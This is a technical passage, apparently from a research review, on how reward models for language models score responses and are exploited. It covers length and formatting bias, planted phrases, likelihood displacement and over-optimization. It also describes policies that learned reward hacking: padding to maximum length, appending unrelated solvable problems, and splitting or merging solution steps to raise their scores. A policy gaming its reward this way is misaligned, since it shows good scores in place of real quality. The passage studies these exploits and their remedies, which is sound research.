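β ln [ π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − β ln [ π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ] + α ( |y⁺| − |y⁻| )

where |y| is the number of tokens in y. Suppose people choose 300-token responses over 100-token ones 55% of the time, for no reason except length. With α = 0.001, the new term is 0.2, which already accounts for that preference, so the log-ratios don't need to differ. The paper reports a meaningful improvement in results that control for length. The developer still has to choose α, and a value that is too large penalizes long answers that people prefer for good reasons.

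### How a scoring head learns length

A scoring head's score doesn't accumulate over tokens, but the head can still learn length from the hidden representation. If one response in every training pair is 200 tokens longer and people choose it 60% of the time, a head that scores only on length would fit the data best by adding ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points for those 200 tokens. That is twice the advantage in the first likelihood-ratio example.

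In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) measured the correlation between score and length in a 2-billion-parameter model with an ordinary scoring head. It was 0.49 on the hardest pairs in *RM-Bench*, where the wrong answer is longer or better formatted than the right one. Their design, which builds the score from a few non-negative factors, reduced it to 0.12.

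Whether longer answers score higher or lower depends on the data. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary scoring heads trained on mathematics gave lower scores to longer solutions. Neither result completely isolates length, because both pool answers to different prompts. Long solutions often belong to hard problems, and preference pairs don't fix the overall level of scores for each prompt.

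### When the wrong answer looks better

*RM-Bench* separates style from content within each prompt by including three versions of every answer: one concise, one detailed in plain text, and one detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. In one example, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, a scoring-head judge, gave a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

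The next table breaks down ranking accuracy by which answer has the more elaborate style. A judge unaffected by style would be about equally accurate in all three columns.

| Judge | Type | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scoring head | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, 8B | Scoring head | 86.5% | 71.3% | 43.3% |
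| Nemotron-340B-Reward | Scoring head | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Tulu 2 DPO, 13B | Likelihood ratio | 86.9% | 66.7% | 37.7% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | Likelihood ratio | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork had the best overall accuracy of the nearly 40 judges in the benchmark, but it did worse than guessing on pairs where the wrong answer was more elaborate. Its accuracy on those pairs was about 30% for mathematics and code.

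Of the two DPO judges, Tulu 2 DPO favors elaborate answers even more than the scoring heads do, while SOLAR favors plain ones. This difference fits the arithmetic above, in which a likelihood ratio can reward or penalize length. SOLAR's preference also fits the audit by Zang and colleagues, where its confidence in correct responses fell when they became longer or gained formatting. But these judges differ in their training data and base models. The matched Tulu 2.5 comparison, which DPO won, has no published breakdown by style, so it's unclear which scoring rule handles style better.

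### Scoring heads on pairs of equal length

Judges can also make mistakes of this kind when length and format are the same. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs, each with a sound response and a flawed one designed to look good. About two thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these, two attorneys wrote or revised the sound responses, and a language model rewrote each one to add a single kind of flaw while keeping its length and structure. The flawed versions were 1% longer on average. The remaining pairs came from an existing test of how well judges follow instructions.

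The eight scoring heads tested, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, gave the sound response the higher score in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. Five of the eight fell below 50% in at least one of the 13 categories. The lowest result was 21%, from a 3-billion-parameter judge on pairs where the flawed response left out needed caveats. FsfairX got 40% in the same category.

Some of these flaws affect content as well as style. A legal answer that omits a required step is worse in content, so a judge that misses the omission may lack legal knowledge. The results still show that a dedicated scoring head is clearly susceptible to persuasive presentation. Liu and colleagues tested no likelihood-ratio judges, so their benchmark can't be used to compare the two scoring rules.

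### Editing the head

HARVE, the remedy that Liu and colleagues propose, uses the fact that a scoring head is a single list of weights. It takes training pairs in which the judge preferred the flawed response, and averages the difference between the two hidden representations. The result is a direction v, scaled to length one, that represents what misled the judge. HARVE then removes part of that direction from the head:

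u_new = u − s (u · v) v

where s is the strength of the edit. In practice it removes up to four such directions at once, one for each of the judge's worst categories.

If v = (0, 0.6, 0.8), the head u = (1.5, 0.5, 0.2) from the earlier example gives u · v = 0.46, so a response whose representation moves two units along v gains 0.92 points. With s = 1, the head becomes (1.5, 0.22, −0.17) and the same move doesn't change the score. With s = 1.25, the move lowers the score by 0.23 points. The values of s that worked best ranged from 1.1 to 2.5, so the edited heads penalize these directions instead of ignoring them.

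Average accuracy across the eight judges rose from 62% to 86% on the targeted categories, while fine-tuning on the same examples reached about 70%. In the other categories, five judges improved and three lost up to 2 points. Accuracy on the hard pairs from *RM-Bench* rose from 56% to 62%, although Liu and colleagues chose the edit's strength partly based on that benchmark. These averages come from their results for each judge. The gains in their summary are smaller, at 21 points on the targeted categories and 2.4 on *RM-Bench*.

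They also tried removing only a general style direction, estimated from the difference between sound responses that were long and ones that were short. This lowered accuracy on the targeted categories by just 0.8 points on average, so the heads weren't just rewarding one style.

A likelihood-ratio judge has no separate scoring weights to edit. Its score depends on the unembedding matrix at every position, and any change to that matrix also changes what the model writes.

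### A phrase that scoring heads learn to reward

To test a lexical cue, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones in a set of human preferences, then trained scoring heads on the modified data. When only one response in a training pair has the phrase, it is the chosen one 94% of the time. If the phrase is unrelated to the responses' other features, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the phrase adds ln 16, or about 2.8 points, to a response's score.

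At test time, they added the phrase to 30% of both chosen and rejected responses. An ordinary scoring head ranked 59.2% of the pairs correctly, compared with 70.6% for one trained and tested on unaltered data. If the phrase appeared independently in the two responses, 42% of test pairs had it in only one. A judge that decided those pairs by the phrase alone, and ranked 70.6% of the rest correctly, would score about 62%. The ordinary head scored slightly lower, so it had probably also learned less about quality.

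This result shows that a scoring head can rely heavily on particular words when the training data reward them. The paraphrase experiments test whether a judge recognizes the same meaning in new words, and a head can do that while still adding points for a stock phrase. Yang and colleagues didn't train a DPO judge on the altered data for comparison, though that would be easy to do.

Their remedy, CausalRM, splits the hidden representation into two smaller vectors and gives the scoring head only one of them. A second head learns to predict people's choices from the other vector, and training pushes the model to make that impossible. A decoder must reconstruct the original representation from both vectors, so the model can't simply discard information. CausalRM's accuracy fell only 1.7 points, from 72.3% on unaltered data to 70.6% with the added phrase.

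It isn't clear why this works so well. The phrase predicts people's choices in the altered training data, so the second head should push it into the vector that the scoring head uses. The improvement may instead come from a penalty on how much information that vector can hold.

### What optimization does to a small flaw

A judge can rank nearly every ordinary pair of answers correctly and still be a poor target for training. Suppose 10% of a reference model's answers are correct, 89% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 1% are wrong but padded with text that raises the judge's score. The judge gives correct answers 1 point, ordinary wrong answers 0, and padded wrong answers 1.5. If each test pair contains a correct answer and a random wrong one, the judge's accuracy is about 99%.

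The best policy for this judge multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β), as in the derivation of DPO. A lower β lets the policy move further from the reference model.

| β | Correct answers | Padded wrong answers | Average score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 10% | 1% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 23% | 4% | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 11% | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 53% | 39% | 1.11 |
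| 0.1 | 6% | 94% | 1.47 |

In over-optimization, the judge's average score keeps rising while the share of correct answers rises and then collapses. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton documented this pattern in 2023. They used a large reward model instead of people to provide labels, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimized policies against the smaller models. As the policies moved away from their starting point, the smaller models' scores kept rising while the large model's scores peaked and fell.

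*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), attributes such failures partly to compression. A single score can't represent everything people care about, so very different responses can get the same score. Verbosity and formatting are easy to produce, so a policy under strong pressure to raise its score will tend to produce more of them before its reasoning improves.

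Newer experiments show the same pattern with current models. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies against four judges, which were all scoring heads or variants of them and were built from the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The next table compares the judges' ranking accuracy with the share of problems the resulting policies solved. The policy solved 66.9% before reinforcement learning.

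| Judge | Pairs ranked correctly | Problems solved by the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring head | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM's accuracy as a judge was less than 2 points below the ordinary scoring head's, but the policy trained with it had a solve rate 20 points lower. During training, InfoRM's scores and the policy's real accuracy diverged sharply. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is therefore a poor guide to how a judge will behave once a policy can exploit its weaknesses during training, so the matched accuracy studies provide limited evidence about reward hacking with either scoring rule.

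Duan and colleagues found over-optimization without training the policy further, by sampling many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, an ordinary scoring head increasingly picked answers that a stronger judge rated worse, while their own design continued to agree with the stronger judge.

A more specific measure of accuracy can be more informative. *RM-Bench* compared four scoring heads from the Tulu 2.5 series. The heads that were more accurate on chat when the wrong answer was more elaborate also produced policies that relied less on length and formatting. Four heads are too few to establish how strong that relationship is.

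### Over-optimization inside DPO

DPO can over-optimize even though it has no separate judge for a policy to exploit. The trained model is by construction the best policy for its own likelihood-ratio score, at the β used in training. If that score is too high for some kind of response, the model already writes such responses too often.

DPO also learns from a fixed set of responses and doesn't generate new ones, so nothing in the data corrects the model if it shifts probability to a bad response that no pair contains. In 2024, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues tracked the quality of DPO and related models as training moved them away from the reference model. Quality rose and then fell, much as Gao and colleagues had found with separate reward models. So removing the scoring head doesn't remove the problem, although the two sets of experiments don't show in which approach the problem is worse.

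### When the chosen response loses probability

DPO training can also lower the probability of the chosen response, as it did for "Yes" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

Because probabilities sum to 1, the lost probability moves to other responses. For example, the reference model might give the chosen response a probability of 60%, the rejected one 30%, and all other responses together 10%.

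| Response | Before training | After training | Score with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 60% | 40% | −0.04 |
| Rejected | 30% | 5% | −0.18 |
| All others | 10% | 55% | 0.17 |

The judge ranks the training pair correctly, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63. But the policy now usually writes something that appears in neither response. If the other responses all gained in the same proportion, the judge scores them all above the response people chose. They may include harmless variants of that response and others much worse than the rejected one.

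With an ordinary scoring head, training can lower the scores of both responses in a pair without raising the scores of other responses, because the scores don't have to add up to a fixed total.

Displacement is a different failure from reliance on lexical cues. It affects the exact responses in the training set and can occur even in a judge that ranks every paraphrase correctly. A judge can also raise the probability of the chosen response and still misrank a paraphrase of the same pair. Razin and colleagues treat displacement as a problem of optimization and reliance on cues as one of generalization. The two share some mathematics, since the formula for how a training step changes the score of a new wording is adapted from the earlier analysis of displacement.

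### Training policies with both judges

To compare reward hacking fairly, researchers would need to train both judges from the same language model on the same preference pairs, then use each to train a policy. Lin and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind. They trained both judges from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on UltraFeedback. They then had a policy already trained with DPO answer new prompts, labeled the answers with one of the judges, and trained the policy on those labels with DPO again. They did this for two rounds.

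The table shows how often each policy's answers beat GPT-4's on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, after a correction for length. The original Gemma model had a win rate of 5.9%.

| Judge that labeled the new answers | Before the new rounds | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring head | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |
| Likelihood ratio | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

The scoring head improved the policy by almost 4 points, while the likelihood ratio improved it by 1 point. This is a practical reason to train a separate judge, but reliance on surface features may not explain the gap. The likelihood-ratio judge came from the same DPO training as the policy, so its labels may have added little new information. In theory, if the new rounds kept the same β and reference model, the starting policy would already be optimal for that judge. A scoring head makes different errors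 from the policy's own score, so its labels can add information even if it is no better at judging.

The experiment also provides little evidence about reward hacking. Both policies were still improving after two rounds, so neither had reached the point where further optimization made it worse. The win rates don't show whether the judges' scores had started to rise faster than quality. If training with one judge had made the policy write longer answers, the correction for length would hide much of the effect.

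## Judges that give their verdict in words

A written-verdict judge answers a question about a response, such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and its score is the probability of "Yes". Some write an assessment first, and the score comes from the assessment's conclusion.

These judges help test whether producing text makes a judge depend on wording. Like DPO, they compute their scores from next-token probabilities, but a response can score well even if its own words are improbable.

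### From a verdict to a score

A likelihood-ratio judge scores every token of the response. A written-verdict judge takes the whole response as input and computes a hidden representation h at the end of the question. It then multiplies h by the unembedding matrix U, and only the results for the verdict tokens affect the score, so a response made of rare words can score high even if the model would almost never write it.

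The probabilities of "Yes" and "No" share one normalizer, which cancels in their ratio:

ln [ P(Yes) / P(No) ] = ( U(Yes) − U(No) ) · h

This is a scoring head with weights u = U(Yes) − U(No). Suppose the weights and hidden representations are the same as in the first scoring-head example, so u = (1.5, 0.5, 0.2). The chosen response, which scored 1.37, gets an 80% probability of "Yes", and the rejected response, which scored −0.55, gets 37%. As long as other tokens have almost no probability, ranking responses by the probability of "Yes" is the same as ranking them by this linear score.

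The usual training loss is different, however. For each pair it is

−ln P(Yes | x, y⁺) − ln P(No | x, y⁻)

This loss treats the chosen response as good and the rejected one as bad, although the pair shows only which one people preferred. A good answer that narrowly lost still gets the label "No". The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it doesn't make this assumption.

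### How a training step affects other wordings

Razin and colleagues also derived how one training step changes a written-verdict judge's score for a new response ȳ, again with fixed hidden representations. If "Yes" and "No" share all the probability, their formula simplifies to

ΔP(Yes) ≈ 2η a(1 − a) [ (1 − b) h̄ · h⁺ − c h̄ · h⁻ ]

Here a, b and c are the current probabilities of "Yes" for the new, chosen and rejected responses, and h̄, h⁺ and h⁻ are their hidden representations. The formula has no term for whether two responses share a word.

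If all three probabilities start at 50%, the change is 0.25η h̄ · (h⁺ − h⁻), which has the same form as the scoring head's. With the vectors from the earlier example and η = 0.1, one step raises the probability of "Yes" for "My response would be certainly" by about 3.8 percentage points and lowers it for "I lean toward nope" by about 2 points.

In a likelihood-ratio judge, synonyms compete for probability. In a written-verdict judge, "Yes" competes with "No", which is exactly what training should achieve.

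The formula is more complicated if the model often answers with a token other than "Yes" or "No". Suppose it gives "Yes" and "No" 5% probability each and an unrelated token the other 90%. Training it to answer "No" for the rejected response mostly takes probability from the unrelated token, and this can also raise the probability of "Yes" for similar responses. The effect fades as the model learns to answer with one of the two words.

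### Accuracy on reworded answers

In the agree-or-disagree experiment, the written-verdict judges ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, as the scoring heads did. Razin and colleagues then repeated their chat and mathematics experiments with written-verdict judges, using the same six language models and training pairs. The judges gave their verdicts without writing any reasoning.

| Trained on | Tested on | Scoring head | Written verdict | Likelihood ratio |
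|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Original chat answers | 75.2% | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Reworded chat answers, three sets | 66.5% | 66.6% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code, three sets | 62.1% | 61.6% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | *RewardBench* mathematics | 98.8% | 91.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code, five sets | 50.5% | 56.3% | 51.7% |

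After training on chat, the written-verdict judges scored higher than the likelihood-ratio judges on reworded answers, or within a point of them, in all 18 comparisons on each of the three test sets.

These judges also lost less accuracy than scoring heads when the wording changed. Their accuracy fell by 4.7 points after paraphrasing and 5.4 points after translation into French, compared with 6.5 and 10.7 points for the scoring heads. This may be partly because the judges were less accurate on the original answers.

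The written-verdict judges shared the scoring heads' weakness. After training on chat, they got 49.7% on the *RewardBench* mathematics pairs, while the likelihood-ratio judges got 73.7%. Both kinds of judge compute scores from next-token probabilities, so that alone doesn't explain the likelihood-ratio judges' advantage on those pairs.

This comparison is well matched on models and data, and every judge processes each response once, although a likelihood-ratio judge also runs its reference model. However, the written-verdict judges used the Yes/No loss, while the other two used Bradley–Terry. This difference probably doesn't explain the written-verdict judges' advantage on reworded answers, because scoring heads have the same advantage with the Bradley–Terry loss.

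### The same model with four scoring methods

A written-verdict judge can work without any preference training, because the model has already learned how to use words like "Yes" and "No". Its accuracy then depends heavily on how the developer obtains the score. *RMGAP*, the benchmark in which the prompt determines the right style, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four methods:

| Scoring method | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of four chosen |
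|---|---|---|
| Verifier, from the probability of a verdict token | 66.8% | 43.8% |
| EndoRM, also from token probabilities | 61.3% | 37.2% |
| Listwise judgment | 58.2% | 36.8% |
| Pointwise judgment | 43.8% | 20.0% |

The model stayed the same, so the 23-point range comes from the scoring methods and prompts. The pointwise result is below chance, possibly because of ties rather than a preference for the wrong responses. *RMGAP* counts a tie as a mistake, and a judge that rates responses one at a time on a coarse scale will often give two of them the same rating. If 30% of pairs tied and the judge ranked 62.5% of the rest correctly, its accuracy would be 43.8%.

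The best scoring head in the main comparison, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, ranked 70.0% of pairs correctly. It had a different base model and extensive preference training, so we can't tell from the 3-point gap which scoring rule is better. *RMGAP* also measured whether a judge ranks the responses in the same order when the prompt is paraphrased. The scoring heads tended to be both accurate and consistent, while generative judges showed more of a tradeoff between the two. This test measures sensitivity to the wording of the prompt rather than the wording of the responses.

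### Does written reasoning reduce reliance on style?

A judge that writes an assessment could check the facts before it reaches a conclusion, which might make it less susceptible to length and formatting. *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests this fairly directly by comparing an ordinary scoring head with CLoud, which writes a critique and then applies a scoring head to it. Both started from the same 3-billion-parameter model and used the same 10,000 preference examples. The table shows their accuracy on *RM-Bench*.

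| Source of the preference labels | Judge | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Scoring head | 91.9% | 62.3% | 13.6% |
| GPT-4o | Critique, then score | 87.1% | 59.2% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Scoring head | 89.8% | 60.7% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Critique, then score | 87.7% | 58.4% | 20.3% |
| Existing labels | Scoring head | 81.7% | 64.5% | 43.2% |
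| Existing labels | Critique, then score, taught by GPT-4o | 68.3% | 57.1% | 45.4% |

Writing a critique helped a little when the wrong answer was more elaborate, but it lowered accuracy when both answers had the same style. The training data mattered far more. The judges in the first four rows were trained on responses that other models generated and a language model labeled, and they nearly always chose the more elaborate answer. The same scoring head improved by 23 to 30 points on the hardest pairs when it was trained on the dataset's existing labels.

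The critiques also used extra computation, so a lack of it doesn't explain why they did worse. A 3-billion-parameter model may write poor critiques. But style also influenced larger models that gave judgments without preference training. On pairs where the wrong answer was more elaborate, GPT-4o got 48.2% right and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct got 54.1%.

### A length exploit that a written-verdict judge avoided

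The best-known case in favor of written verdicts comes from reinforcement learning. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to respond with empathy, which has no correct answers to check against. They built two judges from the same preference dataset. One was WorldPM, a scalar judge with 72 billion parameters. The other, with 32 billion parameters, compared a response with a reference answer, wrote out its reasoning and picked the better one.

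WorldPM was more accurate than the written-verdict judge on held-out pairs (98.0% vs. 93.3%) and on pairs from another source (78.3% vs. 69.0%). But the written-verdict judge took a harder test, because it had to pick the right response in both orders. A judge guessing independently each time would pass 25% of those tests, while a scalar judge would get 50% by guessing.

Reinforcement learning reversed the ranking. With WorldPM, the chatbot's responses grew to the maximum length within a few training steps, while the reward kept rising. With the written-verdict judge, the reward rose steadily. Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to their data, in which the chosen responses were usually longer. They checked by hand and found that longer responses often were better, but WorldPM had learned to reward length too much.

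This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule. The judges had different base models and sizes. The smaller one was also trained on selected examples of reasoning and had its own round of reinforcement learning, and it used more computation for each verdict. During the chatbot's training, a second judge was used alongside the smaller judge to reward humanlike writing.

The way the researchers turned judgments into rewards also affected the length exploit. The written-verdict judge gave a reward of 1 if the response beat the reference answer and 0 otherwise. When they made WorldPM compare responses with a reference answer too, the exploit began after about 4,000 training samples instead of 3,000. Replacing WorldPM's continuous reward with a yes-or-no one also delayed it. If padding raises a response's chance of beating the reference from 70% to 90%, a continuous reward rises,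 but a yes-or-no reward stays at 1. Neither change eliminated the exploit, so the remaining difference between WorldPM and the written-verdict judge could come from the scoring rule, the reasoning, the training or the base model.

Other written-verdict judges failed in the same project. The researchers first asked leading language models whether each response sounded human. The chatbot learned to write strange text that these models accepted. They then trained two judges of their own for this task:

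- One took only the response as input. It was right on 90.8% of ordinary test examples and 90.6% of a set of especially misleading ones. But in reinforcement learning, the chatbot learned to sound natural at the expense of making sense.
- The other also took the conversation as input. It got only 31.3% of the misleading examples right, yet it was the only one of the two that worked in reinforcement learning.

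### When written verdicts fail

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found more ways to exploit written verdicts, this time in mathematics. They fine-tuned three judges from the same 14-billion-parameter model, using labels from the same set of solutions. One gave only a final verdict, one also marked each step as correct or incorrect, and one explained its judgment of every step.

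In the first runs, the policy learned to attempt the assigned problem and then append an unrelated problem that it could solve. The judges gave these responses full marks, while accuracy on real tests fell to nearly zero. Written reasoning didn't prevent the exploit. With judges that checked each step of a response, the policy reached the maximum reward within 50 to 100 training steps, whether or not the judges gave explanations. The verdict-only judge wasn't exploited until about training step 400.

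The researchers stopped this by giving no reward to responses with more than one final answer or with text after the answer. With those rules in place, written reasoning did help:

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy of the policy on three mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| Final verdict only | 33.5% |
| Verdict on each step | 34.0% |
| Explanation and verdict on each step | 41.1% |
| Comparison with the known correct answer | 38.0% |

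The judge that wrote explanations was slightly worse at finding the first error in a solution than the one that gave step verdicts without explanations (F1 of 65.7 versus 67.5), but training with it produced a better policy. The three judges had the same base model and much the same data, so the explanations probably caused the 7-point gain, though they also required more computation.

Other exploits came from the reward formula. When 40% of the reward depended on the share of correct steps, the policy split easy calculations into many small ones. In one example, a solution grew from 19 steps to 39. Another formula divided the reward by the number of steps, so the policy put its whole solution into a single step. Rahman and colleagues didn't use a scoring head in reinforcement learning, so their results can't show whether one would have been easier or harder to exploit.

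### Producing text and depending on its wording

The reinforcement learning studies change too many things at once to settle the question about wording. Razin and colleagues' comparison is more informative because their written-verdict judges keep much of what makes DPO generative. These judges use the unembedding matrix and the softmax, and their scores are probabilities of generating a token. They still handle paraphrases about as well as scoring heads do, so producing text doesn't by itself make a judge depend on wording. DPO's dependence on wording more likely comes from scoring the response's own words.

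A written-verdict judge can still learn to reward a stock phrase. The phrase affects the hidden representation, so if it predicts people's choices in training, it can make "Yes" more probable, just as it can raise a scoring head's score. Nobody seems to have trained a written-verdict judge on the data in which Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to most of the chosen responses. Training one on that data with the Bradley–Terry loss on the log-odds of "Yes", with and without written reasoning, would separate the effects of the loss, the reasoning and the scoring rule.
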